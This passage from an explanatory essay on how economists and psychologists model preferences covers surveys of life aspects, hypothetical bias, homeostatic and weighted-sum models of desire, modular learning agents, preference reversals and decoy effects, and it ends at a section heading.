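These comparisons assume that a point means about the same for sleep as for a child's health. A parent might imagine a one-point change in her child's health as much bigger than a one-point change in her own sleep. The researchers recalculated the results using the typical spread of ratings on each aspect instead of points, and the order hardly changed. This is reassuring, but respondents had still answered questions about points, so they may have imagined bigger changes for some aspects than for others.

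### One utility function with many components

Other researchers might call the 126 aspects separate desires, or components. But Benjamin and colleagues model each person with one utility function, which converts the whole vector of ratings into a single number. Their work shows that an economist can account for people's many desires and still assume one ranking.

A single function can also explain some changes of mind. If an extra point of sleep is worth more to someone who has slept badly, the woman may choose sleep on Monday and exercise on Thursday without any change in the function. The survey offers some support for this, since for many aspects, people who rated their current level lower placed more value on an extra point. This was especially true of aspects for which respondents said that people who don't want more usually have plenty already. However, this compares different people's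 ratings of a whole year, so it is only indirect evidence about one woman on two evenings.

The researchers assumed, without testing it, that each person has a single utility function, and they treated any answer that didn't fit as error. Respondents could tick a box to say that a choice made no sense and then select a reason, such as indifference or the two aspects being too similar. Being unable to compare the aspects wasn't on the list, though respondents could type in their own reason. A survey like this is therefore unlikely to detect incomplete preferences.

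The researchers checked their estimates against answers to simpler questions. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates correlated at 0.84 with ratings of each aspect's importance, 0.87 with how eager people were to have more of it, and 0.93 with how much they would give up for it. People evidently answered different kinds of question consistently. But all of these measures rely on what people say, and some biases could affect them all.

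One such bias is the wish to look good, since few parents would admit to caring more about status than about their children's health. The researchers asked respondents which aspects people might understate their desire for, to avoid looking bad. The answers explained about 15 percent of the variation in the estimates, and adjusting for them left the ranking much the same. But the adjustment may remove real preferences along with the bias, because caring about one's children is both admirable and common. Other common remedies can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive, according to *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of such biases. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on stated preferences, and suggest testing the method on real choices.

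### Would people choose what makes them happy?

Some economists use reported happiness as a measure of utility, which makes sense only if people prefer whatever they expect to make them happiest. In *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2010) tested whether they do, using 1,066 patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, 633 Cornell students and a representative sample of 1,000 American adults. One question described two jobs, one paying $80,000 a year that allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night and another paying $140,000 that allowed about 6. The researchers asked respondents which job would make them happier and which they would choose.

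In their answers, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83 percent of the time on average, but agreement ranged from well below 50 percent to above 95 percent depending on the scenario, the respondents and how the researchers asked. It was lowest in scenarios based on what students considered important decisions in their lives. When one option paid more, people were more likely to choose it than to predict that it would make them happier. Expected happiness was still the best single predictor of choice, but a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status helped explain the rest.

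Perhaps people choose the money because others expect them to, but would prefer to be happy. The researchers reply that social pressure would more likely push people towards the lower-paid option. That seems right for some of their scenarios, but a student whose parents want her to have a well-paid career may feel pressure towards the better-paid one. Either way, the study compares two things people said, so the disagreements are not between what people say and what they do.

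In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky argue that reported happiness and satisfaction are not enough to measure welfare, and that standard choice-based methods also mismeasure it because preferences depend on the options available. They propose combining the two approaches.

### When the money is not real

People often say they would pay more for something than they actually pay. Researchers measure this hypothetical bias by asking some people what they would pay and having others actually pay. John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 studies in 2001 and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues found an average ratio of stated to actual payments of 2.6 across 83 comparisons from 28 studies. The median was 1.35; a few studies with very large gaps raised the average. In a typical survey, people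 seem to overstate what they would pay by about a third, though researchers can't know in advance whether a new survey will be typical.

The bias may matter less for trade-offs between features. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment by Jayson Lusk and Ted Schroeder in which people exaggerated how much they would pay for a beef steak. However, the extra amount they would pay for a better steak did not differ significantly between hypothetical and real purchases. In the logit example, someone who is too quick to say yes to any evening out might still reveal how she trades sleep against company. The experiment is some reason to trust relative values more than totals, but it isn't much evidence about loneliness because it only tested choices about steak.

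One remedy is to tell respondents that people usually overstate what they would pay, and ask them to answer as if the money were real. This is called a cheap-talk script. In laboratory experiments in 1999, Ronald Cummings and Laura Taylor found that a long script removed the bias. When List tried a script with people bidding for a sports card, it worked on ordinary collectors but not on experienced dealers. Results since then have been mixed. A script may also lower everyone's answers, including accurate ones, so a lower average doesn't prove that individual answers have become more truthful.

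A better remedy is to make the question consequential, so that respondents believe their answers might affect what happens and what they pay. Suppose a new park is worth £30 a year to the woman, and the council is considering an annual tax to pay for it. She should vote yes if the tax is £20 and no if it is £40, because lying could only make the outcome she doesn't want more likely. This works for a single yes-or-no vote at a fixed price. If the council instead asked her to name an amount, she might say £100 to get the park built if she expected others to pay for it, or £5 if she expected to pay whatever she said.

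Experiments support this reasoning. Carson, Theodore Groves and List found in 2014 that people voted much as they did in a binding vote when their vote had some chance of counting, but voted differently when it had none. Robert Johnston surveyed Rhode Island residents about a public water supply before a binding referendum on it, and their answers did not differ significantly from the actual vote.

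However, respondents have to believe that the council might act on the result and charge them for it. That is plausible for a park or a water supply, which governments build and tax people for. It is much less plausible for loneliness, sleep or a child's health, because no council can credibly offer the woman five points less loneliness for £20 a year.

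## The view that desire has several components whose weight changes with circumstances

The researchers who compared 126 aspects of life assumed that each person combines them in one fixed utility function. Other researchers, many of them psychologists and neuroscientists, start from the separate desires. In their view, the woman wants rest, fitness, company and quiet all the time, and her circumstances determine how much each counts this evening. According to *In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge*, people have preferences at all because several of their goals are active at once and conflict.

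### The weighted sum

The simplest version of the model has two ingredients. Each option x has a list of scores, v(x), which say how much it would do for each component. Each context s has a list of weights, w(s), which say how much each component counts in that context. The value of an option is the weighted sum

w(s)·v(x) = w₁(s)v₁(x) + w₂(s)v₂(x) + …,

and the woman picks the option with the highest value. A discrete choice experiment uses the same kind of sum, but here the weights depend on the context.

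Suppose a woman is choosing between an early night and the gym. An early night scores 4 for rest and 0 for fitness, and the gym scores 0 for rest and 3 for fitness. The weights she gives to rest and fitness depend on how she slept the night before.

| Night before | Weights (rest, fitness) | Early night (4, 0) | Gym (0, 3) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.7, 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 | Early night |
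| Long | 0.3, 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 | Gym |

If the two weights always add up to 1, she switches when the weight on rest crosses 3/7, or about 0.43. The scores are the same on both days, so she hasn't changed her mind about what sleep or exercise does for her.

The meaning of a weight depends on the units of the scores. If a fitness point were half as big, the gym would score 6, and half the weight on fitness would produce the same choices. So a weight of 0.7 on rest shows only how many points of fitness she would give up for a point of rest, not that rest matters more to her than fitness.

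The weights on company and quiet can depend on how she has spent the week. Suppose dinner with friends scores 4 for company and 1 for quiet, and an evening at home scores 0 for company and 4 for quiet. The weight on company starts at 0.8 and falls by 0.2 with each evening she spends with friends.

| Evenings with friends so far | Weights (company, quiet) | Dinner (4, 1) | Home (0, 4) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
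| 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.8 | Dinner |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 | Dinner |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | Home |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | Home |

In this example, her own choices change the weights. An observer who didn't know about the first two dinners would see her refuse an invitation on Wednesday that was identical to one she accepted on Monday.

On any one evening, the weighted sum puts her options in a single ranking. Whether the rankings from different evenings amount to one larger utility function is a separate dispute.

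### Bodily set points

So far the weights move only because the example says so. The best-developed explanation of why they would move starts from homeostasis, the regulation of things like temperature and blood sugar around a set point. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014), the body's state is a list of numbers H = (h₁, h₂, …), and each number has a set point h*. An animal's drive is its distance from all the set points together:

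D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m),

where n and m are constants. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive,

r = D(H before) − D(H after).

Food is therefore rewarding to the extent that it brings a hungry animal closer to where its body should be.

Suppose exercise works like a bodily need, and take n = 4 and m = 2. On Monday the woman is 3 units short of sleep and 2 units short of exercise, so her drive is √(81 + 16), or about 9.8. An early night would cut the sleep deficit to 2 and lower the drive to √(16 + 16), or 5.7, for a reward of 4.2. The gym would cut the exercise deficit to 1 and lower the drive only to √(81 + 1), or 9.1, for a reward of 0.8. By Thursday she is 2 units short of sleep and 3 units short of exercise, so the gym now has the reward of 4.2 and the early night the reward of 0.8.

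For a small change, the reward is approximately a weighted sum of the improvements in each need, and with these constants each need's weight is proportional to the cube of its deficit. On Monday, a little sleep is therefore worth about 3.4 times (27/8) as much as the same small amount of exercise.

One need can also suppress another. If she were fully rested and still 2 units short of exercise, going to the gym would give her a reward of 3. Being tired cuts this to 0.8, even though the gym improves her fitness just as much. Keramati and Gutkin show that this happens whenever n > m > 1. They cite evidence, for example, that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour in animals and that a calcium shortage reduces their appetite for phosphorus. The same constants imply that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and hungry rats do work harder for food before giving up.

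Animals also act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave animals the same signal before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. By analogy, a woman who expects a bad night on Tuesday might go to bed early on Monday without being tired.

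Under this theory, if she adds up her rewards over a week, each day's drive cancels out except the first and the last, so the total is the drive she started with minus the drive she ended with. A week of steady sleep would then be worth no more than six days of exhaustion followed by a full recovery on Sunday. Keramati and Gutkin prove that this problem disappears if later rewards count for less, because the behaviour that earns the most discounted reward then also keeps the discounted deviations smallest. They offer this as a reason animals discount the future.

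However, drive reduction has long had trouble explaining some of the evidence. Thirsty animals learn to peck a key that delivers water to the mouth, but not one that delivers the same water directly to the stomach, although both relieve thirst. Animals also drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. Keramati and Gutkin reply that animals act on an estimate of what food or water will do for them, which they get from taste and smell. This explains both findings, but it means an observer who knows an animal's deficits still can't predict its choices without knowing how things taste to it. Drive reduction also has trouble explaining boredom. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, a short forum post, describes someone who wants an orange only because he has eaten apples all week. It is hard to identify a bodily deficit that an orange would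 fix and an apple wouldn't.

### Goals as set points

Fitness and company are not obviously bodily needs like water. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* lists social interaction, alongside temperature and hunger, among the things organisms keep within a range, and suggests that too much can be as harmful as too little. That seems plausible for company, but it is a proposal rather than a finding.

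Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, extend the idea by suggesting that people learn new set points for goals such as financial stability, moral worth and professional status, and that an outcome has value when it brings someone closer to these goals. Their example is a student who decides to become a lawyer. She picks this goal without calculating the total reward from every possible career, works out that she needs good exam results to get into law school, and turns down an evening with friends to study.

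Their account predicts that people will like options that serve several goals at once. Suppose the woman is 3 units short of both exercise and company. With the constants used above, a class with a friend that cuts each deficit by 1 is worth about 7.1, while a harder class alone that cuts the exercise deficit by 2 is worth 3.7. A weighted sum with equal weights would value the two classes equally, so it only approximates the set-point account, and does so poorly when one evening changes the deficits a lot. Juechems and Summerfield cite early conditioning experiments in which animals valued a signal for both food and water more than a signal for only one.

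People can change how much weight they give each goal when they are rewarded for doing so. In *A Network for Computing Value Equilibrium in the Human Medial Prefrontal Cortex* (Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues), participants collected two assets over a series of trials, and their earnings depended on whichever asset they had less of. Their choices reflected both what was on offer and which asset they needed. But the experimenters created that need through the payment rule, so the result shows that people can balance two goals and is weaker evidence about whether their own desires work this way.

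Money is a difficult case because people who get richer often keep wanting more. Juechems and Summerfield point to research suggesting that taxi drivers go home once they have earned a target amount, even on busy days, though economists have disputed this. They also accept that people do some things purely because they like them, such as taking another bite of dessert when full or staying longer at a party. If so, distance from a goal can't explain all of the weights.

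### Hunger and snacks chosen a week ahead

The economist George Loewenstein used the term "visceral factors" for states such as hunger, fear, sexual arousal and fatigue, which strongly affect what people want and can change within hours. He argued that people are bad at predicting what they will want in a different state. For example, someone may say after a huge dinner that she will skip breakfast, and then eat her usual breakfast. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate, apparently because they didn't foresee how curious they would become.

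Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested whether hunger has this effect on food choices. They offered free snacks to 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam without telling them it was an experiment. The healthy snacks were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts. Each person chose a snack for delivery at a stated time a week later. Half of them chose just after lunch and half in the late afternoon, when most people would be hungry. The delivery times varied in the same way, which produced four groups of 50. When the researchers returned with the snacks, they let everyone choose again.

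| Hungry when choosing ahead | Hungry on delivery | Unhealthy, chosen a week ahead | Unhealthy, chosen on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 78% | 92% |
| No | Yes | 54% | 88% |
| Yes | No | 44% | 83% |
| No | No | 26% | 70% |

(The last column is calculated from the rates at which people switched.)

The third column fits the weighted model well. If hunger gives more weight to immediate satisfaction and less to health, people who expect to be hungry should choose unhealthy snacks more often, and they did, by about 31 percentage points on average. Being hungry at the time of choosing added about 21 points, though it wouldn't have mattered if people could predict their future weights perfectly. They seem to have started from their current weights and adjusted too little.

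The last column is harder to explain with hunger alone. People in the bottom row had just eaten on both occasions, yet the proportion choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26 to 70 percent. Across all four groups, about seven in ten of those who had chosen fruit changed to something unhealthy, while only about one in twenty changed the other way. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to the extra weight people give to immediate benefits. In their example, fruit has a benefit of 25 when someone eats it and 200 later, chocolate has a benefit of 100 at each time, and any benefit that isn't immediate counts for half. On the day, chocolate is worth 150 and fruit 125. A week ahead, all the benefits are in the future, so fruit is worth 112.5 and chocolate 100.

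Delay is therefore also part of the context, and on average it moved choices by about 33 points, slightly more than expected hunger did. The homeostatic account doesn't explain why someone who is no hungrier than last week should want chocolate more. The researchers also used time of day as a proxy for hunger, so tiredness at the end of a working day may have contributed to the apparent effect of hunger.

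### One learner or several

A person's brain could combine her several needs into a single reward and learn from that, or it could learn about each need separately and combine the results only when she acts. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares the two designs in a computer simulation.

The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It had an internal level for each resource, which started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. Each level fell a little at every step and rose when the agent was near the matching resource, so staying in one place would raise one level while the other three fell. The agent had 30,000 steps to learn to keep all four levels near 5.

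The first design had a single neural network that learned from Keramati and Gutkin's reward, which covered all four needs. The second had four smaller networks, which received the same information but were each rewarded only for their own need. Each of the four networks estimated how much future reward would follow each possible move, and the agent added the estimates and usually took the move with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and the researchers had tuned the settings to suit the single network.

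Learning agents usually have to make some random moves at first, or they may settle too early on a mediocre strategy. The single network needed a long period of random moves to do well, while the four networks matched or beat the best single network with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that pursuing each need makes the agent explore in ways that help it meet the others. When the agent looks for water, the network responsible for food also learns about parts of the grid that the agent would never have visited for food alone.

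Halfway through another run, the researchers fixed one level at 20, a value the agent had never experienced, so that the agent could no longer change it. The agent with four networks kept its other three levels steady, while those of the single-network agent drifted and did not clearly recover.

The number of networks may explain less of this second result than it seems to. In the single network's reward formula, a large deficit or excess in one need shrinks the reward for meeting any other, just as tiredness shrank the reward from the gym. If one level is stuck 15 units above its set point, reducing another need's deficit from 2 to 1 gives a reward of about 0.03, compared with 3 if every other need is satisfied. In the four-network design, each need has its own formula, so the same improvement still gives 3. The single network may have neglected the other needs because it was barely rewarded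 for meeting them. A fairer test would give both designs rewards that add up to the same total.

A later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to various environments. It reports that agents with a separate learner for each need coped better with changing environments and with larger numbers of needs, and suggests that this may be why people have so often described themselves as having "multiple selves". But the advantage probably depends on how separate the needs are. *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation* links the benefits of dividing up a network to tasks in which most variables depend on only a few others. For the woman, an evening at the gym cuts into her sleep, and a bad night makes her next workout worse, so a learner that tracked only fitness would miss an important connection. Mahajan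 (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, also identifies a trade-off between safety and efficiency in agents that combine several estimates of value.

These simulations show that an agent with separate needs can learn well, so a sensible agent doesn't have to start from a single reward. They aren't evidence that people's brains work this way.

### Is there a common currency in the brain?

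Many neuroscientists think that the brain converts everything into a single measure of value, which they call a common currency. On this hypothesis, the woman's brain scores the gym and an early night on the same scale and compares the scores.

The main evidence comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just above the eyes. Some neurons there fire at rates that track how much an animal values an offer, and Juechems and Summerfield note that single cells do this for different drinks regardless of taste. The activity also changes with effort and with how full the animal is, and small variations in it often predict the animal's choice. One would expect this if the brain added up the components of desire with weights that depended on the animal's state.

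In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that the evidence for such values is weaker than it looks. In one of the original experiments, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. If the neurons encoded value on a common scale, their response to an option shouldn't depend on the alternative. Other studies found more stable responses, but Hayden and Niv think most findings show this dependence. They also point out that most neurons in the area have no relationship with value, and that attention, surprise and preparation for movement all vary with value and could explain the activity that seems to track it.

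In a more direct test, researchers showed monkeys pictures that stood for four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 millilitres, and used activity in the orbitofrontal cortex to identify the amount on offer with better-than-chance accuracy. But the activity might have reflected the juice or the picture rather than the value of the offer. Hayden and Niv propose checking whether two offers of 0.05 millilitres, in a combination the monkey has never seen, produce the same pattern as one offer of 0.10. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had tried this.

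They also argue that the brain doesn't need a common currency to choose. Someone looking for a flat can compare flats on price, and consider size only if the prices are similar. In laboratory studies where people have to uncover information piece by piece, they tend to compare every option on one feature before moving on to the next, which is the wrong order for working out each option's total value. An animal can also learn what to do without learning what anything is worth. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, one standard learning method can end up always taking the third action, with a strength of 1 for that action and 0 for the rest. It then chooses well, but no longer stores the information that the fourth action is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

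Hayden and Niv accept that the brain may be able to calculate values when it has to, but doubt that it usually does. O'Reilly's *Unraveling the Mysteries of Motivation* takes a position in between, in which different circuits handle bodily and emotional outcomes, plans of action, and an overall utility that combines several factors.

The critique applies to the weighted sum, as a description of the brain, at least as much as to a fixed utility function, because a weighted sum is also a number on a common scale. If the critics are right, the woman may have several desires without ever adding them up. She might check first whether she is too tired for the gym, and think about fitness only if she isn't. The two accounts predict different choices, because comparing options one feature at a time can produce circular preferences, as with the boxes of Christmas ornaments, while a weighted sum with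 fixed weights cannot. A weighted-sum model could still predict what she does most evenings but, like Afriat's utility function, it might not describe anything in her head.

### When a component earns its place

One objection is that anyone can explain any choice by adding another desire. If the woman stays at home on a night when she is rested, unfit and lonely, we can say that she also wanted to read. The objection is right about the model in its general form. Suppose an early night scores 1 on a component called "early nights" and the gym scores 1 on a component called "gym evenings". Whichever she chooses, we can say that the matching weight was higher, so the model fits any behaviour and cannot predict what she will do. Hayden and Niv similarly warn that if value can change with recent events in any way that fits, it explains nothing beyond those events.

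The remedy is to require that a component predict choices in new contexts. A researcher would record the woman's sleep and her choices for a month, estimate how the weight on rest changes with sleep, and then fix the scores and this rule before looking at any more evenings. The researcher should keep rest as a component if including it improves the predictions for the following month, and drop it if it only improves the fit to the first month.

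For example, suppose she slept badly every Sunday in the first month and went to bed early every Monday. A component called "Monday nights in" would fit these choices as well as rest does. The two explanations predict different choices on the first Monday after a good night's sleep, when she should go to the gym if the component is rest but go to bed early again if it is "Monday nights in".

A new option provides another test of the model. Suppose a yoga class scores 2.5 for rest and 1.8 for fitness. With the weights from the first example, after a short night yoga scores 2.3 and an early night scores 2.8. After a long night, yoga scores 2.0 and the gym scores 2.1. After a middling night, when the weights are equal, yoga scores 2.15, which is higher than both alternatives. So the model predicts that she will go to yoga only after middling nights, although no earlier choice involved yoga.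 The researcher has to get the yoga scores from something other than her choices, perhaps by measuring how rested she is the next morning. Otherwise, the prediction can be adjusted to fit whatever she does.

Hunger does fairly well by this standard. Read and van Leeuwen stated in advance which groups would choose more unhealthy snacks, and the results matched that order. Researchers can also change a bodily need directly by withholding food, water or salt, so they don't have to infer it from choices. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies to salt the homeostatic theory, which predicts that salt's reward value depends on how much the animal needs it. Fitness and company are harder to measure, though a researcher could at least count workouts and evenings with friends.

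The desire for quiet is more doubtful, because the woman might stay at home on the third evening simply because her set point for company is two evenings a week. To find out, a researcher could wait until she has spent two evenings with friends, then offer her a choice between an evening alone at home with noisy building work next door and an evening in a silent library reading room full of people she knows. She should stay at home if she has only had enough company, and go to the library if she wants quiet.

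## The view that preferences are formed in the act of choosing

Offering the woman a noisy flat or a silent library can show whether she wants quiet or less company only if she already wants one or the other. Some psychologists doubt that people usually have such a preference beforehand. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that they often construct one when asked to choose, rate or name a price. He quotes a story that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they aren't anything until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third umpire's view best fits the research.

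This differs from the view that the weights on a person's desires shift with her circumstances. On that view, if a friend asked the woman about the gym twice on the same tired evening, in different words, she should give the same answer. Slovic would expect her answers to differ in some cases, even though her circumstances are the same. To test this, psychologists change the question or the options offered and keep everything else the same.

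### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students to choose between bets presented in pairs.

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | $3.94 |

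About an hour later, each student imagined that he owned a ticket to play each bet, and named the lowest price he would sell it for. Someone with a single ranking should ask more for the bet he would rather play. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83 percent of those cases they later asked more for the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they later asked more for the safe bet only 6 percent of the time. If the students had just been careless, the two kinds of reversal should have been about equally common. They also reported feeling as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about the others.

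No money was at stake in that experiment, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran another in which 14 men played the bets on a roulette wheel and took home between 80 cents and $8. Each man named a selling price for each bet, and a spin of the wheel produced an offer. If the offer was at least as high as his price, he sold the bet for the offer. Otherwise he played it. His price decided only whether he sold, so he did best by naming exactly what the bet was worth to him. Each man went through all the choices and prices three times, with reminders of his earlier answers. When these men chose the safe bet, they still asked more for the long shot 56 percent of the time.

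The experimenter then tried to talk 11 of them out of it. Suppose a man says the long shot is worth $7 and the safe bet $4, but he would rather play the safe bet. The experimenter can sell him the long shot for $7, swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $4. The man has lost $3 without playing either bet. Six men changed an answer after a little persuasion and three more after hearing about this money pump, but two refused to change anything. One participant said his choices and prices were "two different models" and that he wouldn't change them.

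In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, since students may be unusual. In one pair, the safe bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance of losing 24, and the long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 of losing 5. Each chip was worth 25 cents, and both bets paid nine chips on average. Of the gamblers who chose the safe bet, 87 percent asked more for the long shot than for the safe bet.

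Economists had an interest in showing that this was a mistake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 ways in which the effect might be irrelevant to economics, one of which was that people behave oddly when they know that psychologists are running the experiment. They ran it as economists, let people say they were indifferent, and controlled for the order of the questions. When people chose the safe bet, 56 percent of their choices led to a reversal if the bets were imaginary, and 70 percent if they were real. The increase may come from the measure, which also depends on how often people make random mistakes, but real money clearly hadn't removed the effect. A few years later another economist, Robert Reilly, put the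 cash on the desk in front of each person and got somewhat fewer reversals, but still a lot of them.

### Why the price and the choice disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. The safe bet's $4 prize is close to the right price, but the long shot's $16 prize is far too high, and someone who cuts it by half still asks for $8. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and the chance of winning matters more. One man who had asked too much for a long shot explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing, but not when naming his price.

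Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990. Suppose the man who chose the safe bet but priced it at $4 and the long shot at $7 is offered $5 for certain against each bet. If he takes the $5 over the long shot, he had overpriced the long shot. If he plays the safe bet instead of taking the $5, he had underpriced the safe bet. If he prefers the long shot to $5 and $5 to the safe bet, his choices are circular even without considering the prices. Only 10 percent of reversals were circular in this way, while overpricing of the long shot accounted for nearly two-thirds.

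People's choices among the bets and the cash were mostly consistent with one another, so an economist who trusts only choices could keep a single ranking and discard the prices. Slovic and his colleagues object that the data don't show that choice is the true measure and price the distorted one. The objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine the economist's ranking. The mismatch between choices and prices is a bigger problem for contingent valuation, which relies on amounts of money.

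Reversals also occur without gambling. Most people in the 1990 study preferred $1,600 in a year and a half to $2,500 in five years, but three-quarters of them put a higher immediate cash value on the $2,500. When bets offered prizes such as a week's cinema pass instead of money, reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent, as expected if people anchor more easily on a prize that is in the same units as the price they are asked to name.

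Choosing is also biased, towards the option that is better on whatever seems most important. In a study by Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic, one road safety programme would cut casualties to 500 a year for $55 million, and another would cut them to 570 for $12 million. Asked to choose, 67 percent picked the one that saved more people. Other people saw the same figures with one missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. Their answers implied that only 4 percent of them would have picked the programme that saved more people. Filling in the number requires people to say how many dollars a life is worth, which is harder than justifying a choice by saying that lives matter most.

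Tversky and his colleagues modelled this with weights that depend on the type of question. Other psychologists use the same weighted sum to explain how hunger and tiredness change what people want. If the question counts as part of the context, the two views can't be told apart by their mathematics. They differ over whether the change in context gives the person a reason to want something else, as a bad night's sleep does and a request for a price doesn't.

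### What a third option does

Menus can change choices too. In one experiment in Simonson and Tversky's *Choice in Context* (1992), people chose a microwave oven from a catalogue. Half saw two ovens and the other half saw three.

| Oven | Chosen from two | Chosen from three |
|---|---|---|
| Emerson, $110, 35% off | 57% | 27% |
| Panasonic, $180, 35% off | 43% | 60% |
| Larger Panasonic, $200, 10% off | not offered | 13% |

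Adding the larger Panasonic, a poor deal next to the smaller one, made the smaller one more popular. This is called the attraction effect, and the larger Panasonic is the decoy. If everyone chose by a fixed ranking, the smaller Panasonic's share could have risen only by chance. With 60 people in each group, chance might explain this one result, but the experimenters found the same pattern with paper towels and tissues that people could handle.

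The compromise effect occurs even when none of the options is a bad deal. Cameras at $170 and $240 each attracted half of the buyers. When the experimenters added a $470 camera, 22 percent chose the $170 camera, 57 percent the $240 one and 21 percent the $470 one. The cheapest camera lost buyers, although one would expect the new camera to take them mostly from the next most expensive.

Simonson and Tversky suggest that people compare each option with the others available and give disadvantages more weight than advantages. Suppose the woman's early night scores 0 for fitness and 2 for ease, and the gym scores 1 for each. She adds one to an option's total for each point by which it beats another option and subtracts two for each point by which it loses.

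| Menu | Early night | Gym | Third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | −1 | −1 | |
| With a ten-mile run (fitness 2, ease 0) | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| With the same class across town (fitness 1, ease 0) | −1 | 0 | −5 |

She has no preference between the original two options. Adding either the run or the class across town makes the gym her top choice, although she wouldn't choose either addition. The run makes the gym a compromise, and the class across town is a decoy. Simonson and Tversky explain the decoy's effect slightly differently, saying that a good trade looks better beside a bad one. Her scores for fitness and ease never change, and neither do the weights, so a model in which only the weights change with her tiredness wouldn't account for either effect.

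A menu can also carry information. A shopper who sees a $470 camera may learn that $240 isn't extravagant. To rule out this explanation, the experimenters showed people five cameras before offering them two or three, and the effect remained. *Extending Compromise Effect Models* describes a subtler version of the objection, in which people know how their tastes compare with other people's but not what that means in dollars or megabytes. A person who usually wants something average then uses the menu to learn what average is. She would still have a stored preference, but it would be about her place among other buyers rather than about cameras.

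The options people have seen recently also affect their choices. Simonson and Tversky had people choose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or records. Some had first seen gifts in which giving up a coupon gained them $5, and others gifts in which it gained them $15. Everyone then chose between gifts in which it gained them $10. Of those who had first seen the $5 rate, 73 percent took the gift with more cash, compared with 47 percent of those who had first seen the $15 rate. The earlier gifts seem to have taught neither group anything about how much it wanted a book.

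### Do decoys work outside the laboratory?

The attraction effect has been hard to replicate. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argue that it may appear only when a number describes every feature, as with a toaster oven that scores 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. When people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room, a decoy usually made no difference. They also tried to repeat the five published studies they knew of that had found the effect with more realistic options, including two by Simonson and Tversky, and none replicated. In the same year, Yang and Lynn, in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 types of product. Only 11 worked reliably, fewer than they would have expected given the size of the studies. Pictures and meaningful verbal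 descriptions shrank the effect.

Later researchers mostly agree that the attraction effect is real but narrow. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, call it robust when the options are numeric. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, found it in choices between gambles, but it was smaller than earlier studies had suggested and varied greatly between people. In 2025, a preregistered set of experiments found a robust effect in every condition tested, although its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics.

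The decoy effect has replicated less well in experiments with shapes. Ibarra and Suri (2025), in *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice*, asked people to pick the rectangle with the largest area, a task in which decoys had swayed rhesus monkeys. Ibarra (2025), in *Puzzling Failure to Replicate the Decoy Effect*, reports that 50 people did 400 trials each and the effect did not appear. But this task has a correct answer, so the result is weak evidence about preferences either way.

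If the decoy effect depends on numbers, it should concern survey researchers more than gym owners. A discrete choice experiment usually presents its options as a table of features, the format in which decoys work best. The woman knows what an hour at the gym feels like, and she isn't given a numerical score for it.

### Plott's reply

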